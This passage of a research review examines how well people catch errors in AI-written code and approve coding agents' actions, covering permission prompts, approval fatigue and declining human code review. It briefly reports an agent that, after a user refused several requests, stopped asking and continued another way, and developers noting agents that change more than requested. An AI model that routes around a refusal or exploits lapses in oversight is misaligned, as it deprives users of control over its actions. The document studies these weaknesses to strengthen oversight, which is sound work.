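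One task was to write a function that adds a student's name and age to a database. If the function pastes the name straight into the database command, an attacker can enter a command instead of a name and the database will run it, which is called SQL injection. About 36% of people with the assistant wrote code with this flaw, compared with 7% of people without the assistant. The 7% was one person, but the difference was statistically significant. People with the assistant also did significantly worse on an encryption task, while the results for the other three tasks were less clear.

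On every task, people with the assistant were more confident on average that their code was secure. One of them submitted an insecure message-signing function from the assistant after testing it and seeing the tests pass. The instructions had told everyone to expect security-related problems, so participants had a reason to look for them.

Participants whose answers were secure trusted the assistant less than those whose answers were insecure. Their distrust may have made them check more carefully, or they may have known enough about security both to distrust the assistant and to write better code.

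The error rates are weak evidence about current tools. Participants typed requests into a side panel and pasted the answers into their own code, and the model often returned JavaScript when they wanted C. A coding agent now edits the files itself, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. This removes many of the visible errors before the developer sees the code, so the errors that remain are more likely to be silent.

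### Silent and visible defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared how people handle the two kinds of error in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code straight into the file, so participants judged finished work instead of approving single actions. A separate experiment on permission prompts examined how people approve single actions.

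Each participant got correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two and code with a visible failure in two. With a silent defect, the code broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automatic checks. With a visible failure, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before handing over their work, but the instructions warned them that passing did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

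Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They readily spotted the visible failures, although Dissanayake and colleagues give no exact rate. The two results are not fully comparable, because participants could not move on until the checks passed, and the comment told them what was wrong.

People's confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had found a silent defect. In tasks with a silent defect, their confidence that the code met all the requirements averaged 4.13 out of 5. The paper gives no separate averages for correct code and visible failures. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, people rated their confidence 4 or 5. Asking developers how sure they are before merging a change would therefore reveal little about silent defects.

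Everyone saw the warning about the checks, so the experiment can't show whether it prevented any errors. It clearly didn't prevent most of them.

### How people missed a billing error

In one task, participants asked the agent for a function that calculates each member's total from a list of charges. It had to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a member with an approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 would have a total of $40 instead of zero.

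Many people ran only generic checks, such as repeating the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its work. The supplied example may not include a refund, and an agent that overlooked refunds when writing the code can overlook them again when checking it. One participant said that when the test cases and automatic checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

Others tested a specific requirement, but their tests didn't reveal the defect. For example, someone might enter an approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25, and the function would correctly return $40. The test is sensible, but it doesn't check how the function handles refunds.

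Testing the code with a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, but only if the person realises the result is wrong. Some participants had such evidence on the screen and misread it. Someone could easily enter a charge of $40, see a total of $40 and take that as confirmation that the code works.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in all 71 silent-defect tasks:

| What happened | Tasks |
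|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Ran further checks, but only generic ones | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than the required checks, so a reminder to review the code would have been redundant for most of them. The largest group needed to know what to test, so a message such as "try a member with a refund" would probably have helped them more. But whoever wrote that message would have to know where the risk was.

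The billing error was the easiest of the six silent defects, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. The hardest was in a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room. The faulty version also merged back-to-back classes, so one from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became a single two-hour class. Only 1 of 12 people fixed this, yet their average confidence was 4.08. Joining two adjacent classes can look reasonable to someone who doesn't reread the requirement. Because results varied so much between defects, the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

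### Signs of a careful check

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Making the repair probably took up part of the extra time. People also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

The researchers recorded eye movements with smart glasses and heart activity with a watch, but neither measure reliably distinguished successful reviews from failed ones. People who fixed defects seemed to have calmer eye movements overall. But that pattern disappeared or reversed among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other. Software that monitors whether reviewers are looking at the code would not have shown whether they understood it.

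People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their ratings of confidence. The same 16 people rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, in the task where they fixed the defect than in the one where they didn't. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings were not necessarily more thorough than those who gave themselves low ones, so a manager couldn't use the ratings to compare developers.

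More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. This fits the earlier results, in which reviewers needed knowledge as well as suspicion.

Some people know they check too little, so a reminder would give them no new information. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, a student who sometimes accepted AI work without evaluating it called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

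### The effect of seeing a failure

After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it, though their confidence barely changed. They were no more likely to go beyond the required checks, but they became better at recognising a defect when they had evidence of it.

The improvement is encouraging, but practice could also explain it, because no group continued without feedback. One participant who had felt sure of all three tasks failed one and began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Developers at work have less reason to expect a trap, and they seldom find out so soon about defects that cause no visible error. Planted bugs, like the probe trials in visual search, could give them similar feedback.

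A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they completed one task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a single success can undo much of the caution that a failure creates, and the effect of a written reminder would presumably fade at least as quickly.

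The agent's first version was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, far more often than a developer would tolerate in a real tool. People would probably miss an even larger share of silent defects if defects were rare. On the other hand, one participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant. The paper also doesn't report how often people flagged correct code as wrong, so it is unclear whether those who caught more defects were better at telling bad code from good or just more suspicious.

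### Reassuring checks outside the laboratory

Generic checking also seems common in research programming. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of a recent task they had done with AI. About 53% mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Researchers' confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output was not reliably linked to the methods they described. They may have left out some of what they did. Running the code once is a weak check because it will usually reveal a crash, but not an error that produces no warning, such as a refund missed by the program.

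Adding checks can also give false reassurance. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal training in software engineering and relied on AI agents to write and review the code. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result, so missing checks didn't lower the rate.

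The operator responded by recreating specific failures to see whether the tests caught them. For the password-reset links, a developer could temporarily remove the time limit and check that a test fails. This takes a few minutes and works even if she can't follow every line of the code. Since this is a single case with no comparison, it can't show how many errors the practice prevented.

### Reviewing code without understanding it

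People who review an agent's code may also understand it less than people who write the code themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their files and let them accept or reject each change. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

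Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a snippet was for. They could review each change as a diff and read the agent's summaries, but these aids did not give them the same understanding as writing the code.

The students had to answer without looking at their full code, which makes the test harder than a normal review. Students who used an agent did not do clearly worse on questions about how the page would behave if a snippet changed. Those questions are arguably the closest to spotting a bug, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whether programmers accept errors than about how well they understand their code in general.

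In a final task, everyone had to add features with only the chatbot's help. Agent users did slightly better because they started with more complete pages. Once the researchers adjusted for this head start, agent users did worse.

Among agent users, those who accepted changes automatically or pasted the task description into the prompt tended to understand less. This is only a correlation, and students who already understood less may have preferred these shortcuts. None of the students knew beforehand that they would be asked about the code, whereas contributors under LLVM's rule know that they should be able to answer reviewers' questions. Telling half of the students in advance would have helped test whether such a rule makes people read more carefully.

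### Security knowledge that people did not use

Professionals can also fail to apply what they know. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them complete coding tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, though they had just discussed it. Only two caught a security problem that the task description didn't mention.

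One engineer had asked for a function that lets users update their profiles. The AI's version took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by entering that person's ID. The engineer noticed this immediately. The other engineer fixed the bug in the task and then asked the AI whether there were other security concerns. The AI pointed out a way for attackers to overload the system, which the engineer admitted they had not considered.

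The second engineer's question was almost as general as asking an agent to "check" its work, but it did mention security, and it took only a few seconds. This is only one success, though, and an AI that lists three concerns may still miss others.

The interview served as an accidental reminder, much longer than any notice in an editor. It apparently didn't lead the engineers to ask for secure code, but it may still have helped a little, since there was no group without an interview for comparison. One engineer was satisfied with the AI's code in the experiment but said it would not have been good enough at work.

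### AI reviews that redirect attention

These four experiments with programmers measured the problem, and the only possible remedy any of them tested was taking away the AI or the agent. Other researchers have tested aids that might help people find errors, including AI-written reviews.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked 29 developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, to review small programs to which the researchers had added problems such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. The developers did some reviews alone and started others with a review by OpenAI's GPT-4. In a third set, they got a review that listed every added problem, which the researchers had prepared but said came from an AI.

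Developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised. They also focused on the lines the AI review mentioned and searched less elsewhere. As a result, they reported more low-severity issues than developers working alone, but not more high-severity ones. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit for high-severity issues.

The AI reviews didn't save time either, even when they were perfect, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They also didn't make developers more confident in their own reviews.

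Developers working without the AI review commented on quite different parts of the same program. The AI review made their choices more alike. If two people check a change and both start with the same AI review, they are more likely to miss the same bug, so the second person adds less protection.

AI reviewers have improved since then. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested review agents on real bugs from open-source and company projects. On the open-source projects, the share of bugs that the best agent mentioned in its top five comments rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. Agents did much worse on the company projects, where finding a bug more often required knowing the wider project.

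A better AI reviewer could therefore reduce accepted errors even if the people using it check no more carefully. Out of 100 bugs like those in the open-source projects, the best agent would now miss about 28, compared with about 52 in February. But if reviewers look mainly at the code the agent flags, they will find few of those 28. Having people write their own comments before they see the AI's might help. This resembles the forcing function in which people made their own choice first, but Tufano and colleagues did not test it.

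### Highlighting code that may need changes

Highlighting also directs attention and takes less time to read than a review. A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each one. A code editor can highlight the tokens with the lowest probability, on the theory that low probability reflects the model's uncertainty.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested two ways of highlighting AI-written code in an experiment with 30 programmers. One highlighted the tokens that the AI had given the lowest probability. The other highlighted the tokens that a programmer was most likely to edit, which a separate model predicted from what programmers had done in similar situations. Some completions had no highlighting, for comparison.

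Highlighting the likely edits helped people finish faster and make more targeted changes, but highlighting the improbable tokens gave no benefit over no highlighting. One likely reason is that an improbable token isn't necessarily wrong. A variable may have dozens of good names, so each has a low probability. The wrong number in the password-reset code, 1,800,000, is an ordinary way to write 30 minutes in milliseconds, so the model could assign it a high probability even though the rest of the function uses seconds.

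Highlighting improbable words also had mixed results on the LSAT questions, so the model's probabilities are at best a rough guide to where people should look for errors.

Programmers can work faster and make more targeted edits without accepting fewer errors. A model that predicts edits will also highlight code that programmers merely like to rewrite, and it may fail to highlight faults that they usually miss. As with AI reviews, programmers could then spend less time on the unhighlighted lines.

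### Labelling code as AI-made

Some projects ask contributors to label AI-assisted code, as the Linux kernel does with its "Assisted-by" line. A label might make reviewers more careful, though it doesn't show them where a fault is. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to such a label in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*. The experiment involved 111 master's students and 14 professionals, and the researchers analysed responses from 93 of these 125 participants.

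Participants saw four real security holes and chose between two patches for each. The researchers then told them that a person had written one patch in each pair and an AI the other, although AI models had written them all. Participants could then change their choices. The patches had passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked them by hand.

People switched patches in 17% of cases when the patch they had chosen was labeled as AI-written, and in 6% when it was labeled as human-written. Students accounted for the whole difference, with rates of 19% and 6%. Professionals switched in 7% of cases under both labels, but that was two switches out of 28 each time, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on professionals.

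Whenever one patch was labeled "AI", the other was labeled "human", and no group had the chance to reconsider without seeing labels. So it is unclear whether people were avoiding the AI patch or were attracted to the one they thought a person had written. Most explanations did not mention the patch's origin, but people who did mention it were about twice as likely to switch. A few said they trusted humans more.

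Both patches were sound, so switching between them neither caused nor prevented an error. The experiment therefore measured bias rather than the ability to find faults. The label gave no information about the quality of the code, so moving away from a patch because of it is more like a change of threshold than an improvement in discrimination. If a reviewer rejects the only available patch because an AI wrote it, however, the security hole stays open.

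In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), reviewers spent more time on code labelled as AI-made than on identical code without the label. The difference was negligible for short pieces of code but reached 15 seconds, a 60% increase, for one complex piece of 25 lines. The extra time may help if reviewers use it to test an assumption. In *Looks Fine to Me*, though, eye movements were a poor indicator of whether people had found the defect.

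Labels probably work best when only some of the code has them. If an AI helped with nearly every change, labeling each one would give reviewers no more information than a standing notice. If labels lead reviewers to reject sound work, contributors also have a reason to leave them out, which would make the labels less reliable.

### Reminding programmers about security

An experiment by Serafini and others comes closest to testing a responsibility reminder on code. According to Bappy and colleagues, Serafini's team altered ChatGPT's answers to include insecure code and tested whether security prompts and warnings about AI changed what developers did with it. Developers often trusted the insecure suggestions, such as protecting data with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Security prompts and guidelines reduced their use of insecure code. Bappy and colleagues mention no similar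 benefit from the warnings about AI.

This matches the results for notices on other tasks, where specific information seemed to help more than a general warning. A developer who reads that MD5 is unsafe can quickly search the code for it. The same guideline would not help her find the error in the password-reset links, because that code mixes up seconds and milliseconds, which a list of banned methods would not cover.

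None of these experiments tested whether programmers accept fewer errors when told that they are responsible for the AI's code. The proposed experiment with an accountability cue would come close. To reflect how people now work, it would need to use an agent that runs its own tests, so that the remaining defects are mostly ones that cause no visible failure.

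## Approving a coding agent's actions one at a time

The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* judged code after the agent had written it. A permission prompt appears before the agent acts. Some actions do immediate damage that doesn't show up in the diff. For example, a command can delete a database or send a password to a stranger's server, even if the agent's code is correct.

### What a prompt shows

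Most approval prompts in commercial tools show only the command, on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The user has to work out what the command will do, whether the task needs it and whether it can be undone, and the command alone is often not enough to tell. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

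The same paper examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompts gave users too little information. Some reports involved both problems.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

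### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was false, so approving it did not run anything dangerous.

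The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). An automated check, which allows or blocks actions in the user's place, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). It stopped 800 that testers approved, while testers stopped 6 that it allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check stopped it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Check allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
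| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of those 116. Some commands were probably harder for both the testers and the check to recognise.

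This calculation assumes that testers would behave the same way with the check running. If the check allowed routine commands and sent only doubtful ones to users, users would see far fewer prompts and might read them more carefully. Anthropic doesn't report testing that arrangement.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have become tired or used to clicking "approve". The prevalence effect could also have contributed, since every earlier prompt had been harmless. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command. Unless the timing was random, the people who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

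### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and attributed the rate to "approval fatigue". Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe commands, but thinks such a high rate suggests that many users click without reading.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users catch dangerous requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of them dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them, and someone who approved without reading would approve 100%. A user who approves 97% rejects 30 requests, at least 28 of them harmless, and could still have approved both dangerous ones. The experiment is more informative than the usage records because the researchers knew the command was dangerous.

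Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allowed every command, and many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

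Letting an agent act without approval isn't necessarily careless. Some developers run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do. Others supervise by interrupting the agent when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting can stop an agent that is slowly going in the wrong direction, but it usually comes too late to stop a command that deletes files in a second.

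People treat plans very differently from individual actions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, so the developer can compare it with what she wants, whereas she may be much less sure what a shell command does.

A survey of 203 developers supports this explanation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

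Review may therefore work better on plans than on single commands, but rejecting a plan doesn't always mean catching an error, because the developer may simply prefer another design. Nobody has reported how many flawed plans users approve, and in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, asking people questions about an AI's plan didn't clearly reduce how often they accepted flawed work. A plan also can't include commands the agent decides on later.

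### How far the experiment applies

Anthropic sells Claude Code, built the automated check and published these results to explain why it was making the check the default. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how obvious they were. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for a small bias to explain, but the 13.6% figure could be quite different for developers at work.

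Anthropic's testers had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an earlier laboratory experiment on browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. But Anthropic's testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful.

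Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

However, users chose their own mode. Developers working on live systems may have kept manual approval because mistakes there are serious, which would make manual approval look worse. These figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so a mode would appear safer if the safety system flagged more minor problems in it.

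Neither comparison shows how well a careful reviewer can perform. In its earlier post, Anthropic called the automated check "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People did much better in an independent experiment with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people without a software background to approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. People blocked 59.6% of these and 5.9% of the actions the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers rejected harmless commands, but if they did so about as often as ordinary users reject prompts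 (3%), their d′ was about 0.8.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Unwanted actions were also common, and there were too few prompts for people to get very tired. Any of these differences could explain the better result. The two experiments also measured different things, since an action beyond the task isn't always harmful. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been glad of the call.

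Another 35 people first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when the assistant asked. These included 24 of the 56 actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They still felt highly in control. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision until the user is busy with the task.

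### How developers say they decide

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of working faster. This fits the effort account, in which people skip checks that take time and rarely find anything.

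About 77% of developers said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it requires people to notice that a request is unusual, and someone who has stopped reading the prompts can miss it.

These answers look optimistic given the low detection rate in Anthropic's experiment. If nearly half of the testers had read each request carefully, more than 13.6% should have stopped a clearly dangerous command, unless they failed to recognise the danger. But the survey and the experiment involved different groups, and people may be more careful with their own files. A third of those surveyed said they had become less careful over time.

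Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of what users want. A developer who clicks "allow" 40 times may trust the command, or she may be tired and running late. A tool that learns from those clicks could permanently allow a command she approved only because she was tired.

Rejecting an action doesn't always prevent the problem either. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. A user who rejects a command that reads a password file may mean that the agent must not use the password at all, but the prompt records only that the user rejected that one command.

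Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always seem to review its actions carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could be due to chance. But developers who inspected diffs were more careful with some actions, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

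Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey didn't test responsibility reminders, so it can't show that they would fail. But a reminder that only repeats the risks of using agents would tell many of these developers something they already know.

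### Warnings that people see too often

Browser warnings provide a much larger record of how people respond to interruptions. Akhawe and Felt analysed 25 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in 2013. Users clicked through 7% of Firefox's malware warnings, but 70% of Chrome's warnings that a site had failed to prove its identity. The malware warnings were almost always right, whereas a harmless configuration mistake could trigger an identity warning. Permission prompts are more like the identity warnings, since most of them concern safe commands.

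Chrome users clicked through warnings for the most common identity error 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates, which were rarer. About half of the clicks came within 1.7 seconds for the common error and within 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue. But they couldn't tell which warnings were false alarms, so users may have learned correctly that the common error was usually harmless.

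Technical skill didn't reliably make people more cautious. Linux users clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, although the pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings. Requiring extra clicks didn't seem to help much either. Firefox required three clicks to get past an identity warning, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third.

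Later experiments followed the same people over time. In one, people installing phone apps over three weeks heeded permission warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance. In another, a laboratory experiment over five working days, attention also fell, then partly recovered between days. A coding tool could vary the appearance of its prompts too, but users would still need to know what the command does. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) noted that better designs had led more people to heed browser warnings, although many still seemed not to understand them.

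People who review whole changes may also get used to agents' work. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), 400 repeat reviewers approved a larger share of agents' pull requests as they gained experience.

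## Code review records and developers' own reports

Most experiments on review last an hour or less, but pull requests leave a lasting record of who reviewed each change and whether they wrote anything. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used these records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a goal of using AI to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. The company paid for their AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

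The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

### Twice as many changes per reviewer

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, because the company also had more active developers. The number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The kind of review changed too:

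| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **A written comment from a human reviewer** | 39% | 21% |
| **Human approval without any comment** | about 50% | about 50% |
| **An automated AI review** | about 19% | about 84% |

Within months of the new goal, AI review covered more pull requests than human review did. The share of all pull requests approved without comment stayed at about half, but these approvals made up a growing part of the remaining human review.

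The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks more like reviewers running short of time than becoming less careful. By a rough calculation, for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handles 310, and the number with no human review has risen from 11 to about 99.

An approval without a comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong may have nothing to write. As with permission prompts, a record of approvals doesn't show whether someone read carefully or just clicked. There is also slight evidence that people did not approve everything. He and colleagues describe the merge rate for pull requests as stable, but it fell from 91% to 85%, and developers rejected or abandoned the rest.

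Reviewers didn't simply approve AI-written changes either. The researchers compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones were about as likely to get a human review, drew 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end. The decline in human review therefore seems to have affected all changes, whether a person or AI wrote them. But the company applied the labels, and the researchers don't know how it chose which changes to label.

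Careful review did not get faster. Among merged changes with written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge and at least 73 hours in 2026. Overall times recovered because more changes skipped this kind of review, and late in the period the company began approving some of those changes automatically.

### Reverts and later fixes

If weaker review had let many more errors through, the company should have seen more reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) and more bug fixes. The number of reverts did rise, but their share of all pull requests declined slightly. After adjusting for differences between developers, He and colleagues estimate that heavy AI use raised each developer's reverts to 1.4 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. Their data don't link each revert to the change it undid,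 so the researchers can't tell whether developers reverted AI-written changes more often than others.

The researchers checked whether the developer who wrote a merged change opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes than after others. The difference may mean that AI code needed more repair, but it could also reflect busy weeks, when developers open more pull requests of every kind, including fixes for unrelated bugs.

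To allow for this, the researchers also counted pull requests that added new features. This is a placebo comparison, which uses an outcome that the suspected cause should not affect. A bug in one change might lead to a later fix, but it shouldn't lead the developer to build a new feature. New features were more likely after AI-labelled changes too, by 4.8 points. The researchers put the difference between the increases in fixes and new features at 0.3 points, apparently from a separate calculation, and it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78). Developers apparently did more work in general after making AI-labelled changes, and the increase wasn't specific to fixes.

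The comparison is too coarse to rule out a modest increase in bugs. Developers opened a fix within a week of about 45% of their merged changes anyway, and the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the original change. They also didn't count fixes by colleagues. Judging by the p-value, the result is compatible with about two extra fixes for every 100 AI-labelled changes.

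Less reassuringly, the researchers also estimate that with heavy AI use, bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, while new features rose to 2.1 times. They can't tell whether the fixes dealt with old bugs or with new ones in AI-written code. Some of the increase may also come from AI tools giving pull requests clearer titles, which makes fixes easier to count.

The revert rate may have stayed flat because human review had never caught many bugs, so having less of it made little difference. That would fit *Looks Fine to Me*, in which programmers left most silent defects in place. Another possibility is that AI reviewers, which covered most changes by the end, caught bugs that human reviewers no longer did, although the review agents that Yang and colleagues tested missed many bugs, especially in company projects. The code itself may also have improved as developers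 moved to newer models.

It is also possible that errors did increase, but reverts and quick fixes are a poor way to detect them. A bug that keeps password-reset links valid for three weeks instead of 30 minutes is unlikely to prompt a revert within days. He and colleagues looked for fixes within 7 and 14 days, and treat their results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

These explanations can all be partly true, and the last one must be true to some extent for silent defects. The flat revert rate is therefore reasonable evidence that the company did not have a surge in obvious failures, but very weak evidence about the errors for which human review matters most. A company could learn more by randomly assigning some changes to human reviewers and others to AI reviewers, then tracing incidents over the following year back to each group.

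### Open-source projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in open-source GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). About 61% got no review, and AI reviewers alone handled more than half of the rest. Only 16% of all the pull requests had any review from a person.

That figure mostly reflects which projects use agents. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people reviewed 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones, so about 70% of each kind got no human review.

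In those same projects, people did write different kinds of comments on AI-written and human-written pull requests. About 26% of human comments on AI-written pull requests told an AI agent what to do, such as fixing a failed check, compared with 2% on human-written ones. Apart from these instructions and routine commands to other tools, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 AI-written pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones. Those totals include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so there were fewer real assessments.

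GitHub's records also leave out some checking. The person who asked the agent for a change may have read it and merged it without writing a review. Some of the unreviewed pull requests were probably never merged.

Another analysis seems to show that AI-generated code gets more attention from reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhong and others studied 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

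The two findings are compatible because only reviewed changes have conversations. Suppose reviewers used to discuss 89 of every 100 changes, with two rounds each, for a total of 178 rounds. If they now discuss only 68 of every 100, with 11.8% more rounds each, the total falls to about 152, so the average change gets less review even though each review takes more work.

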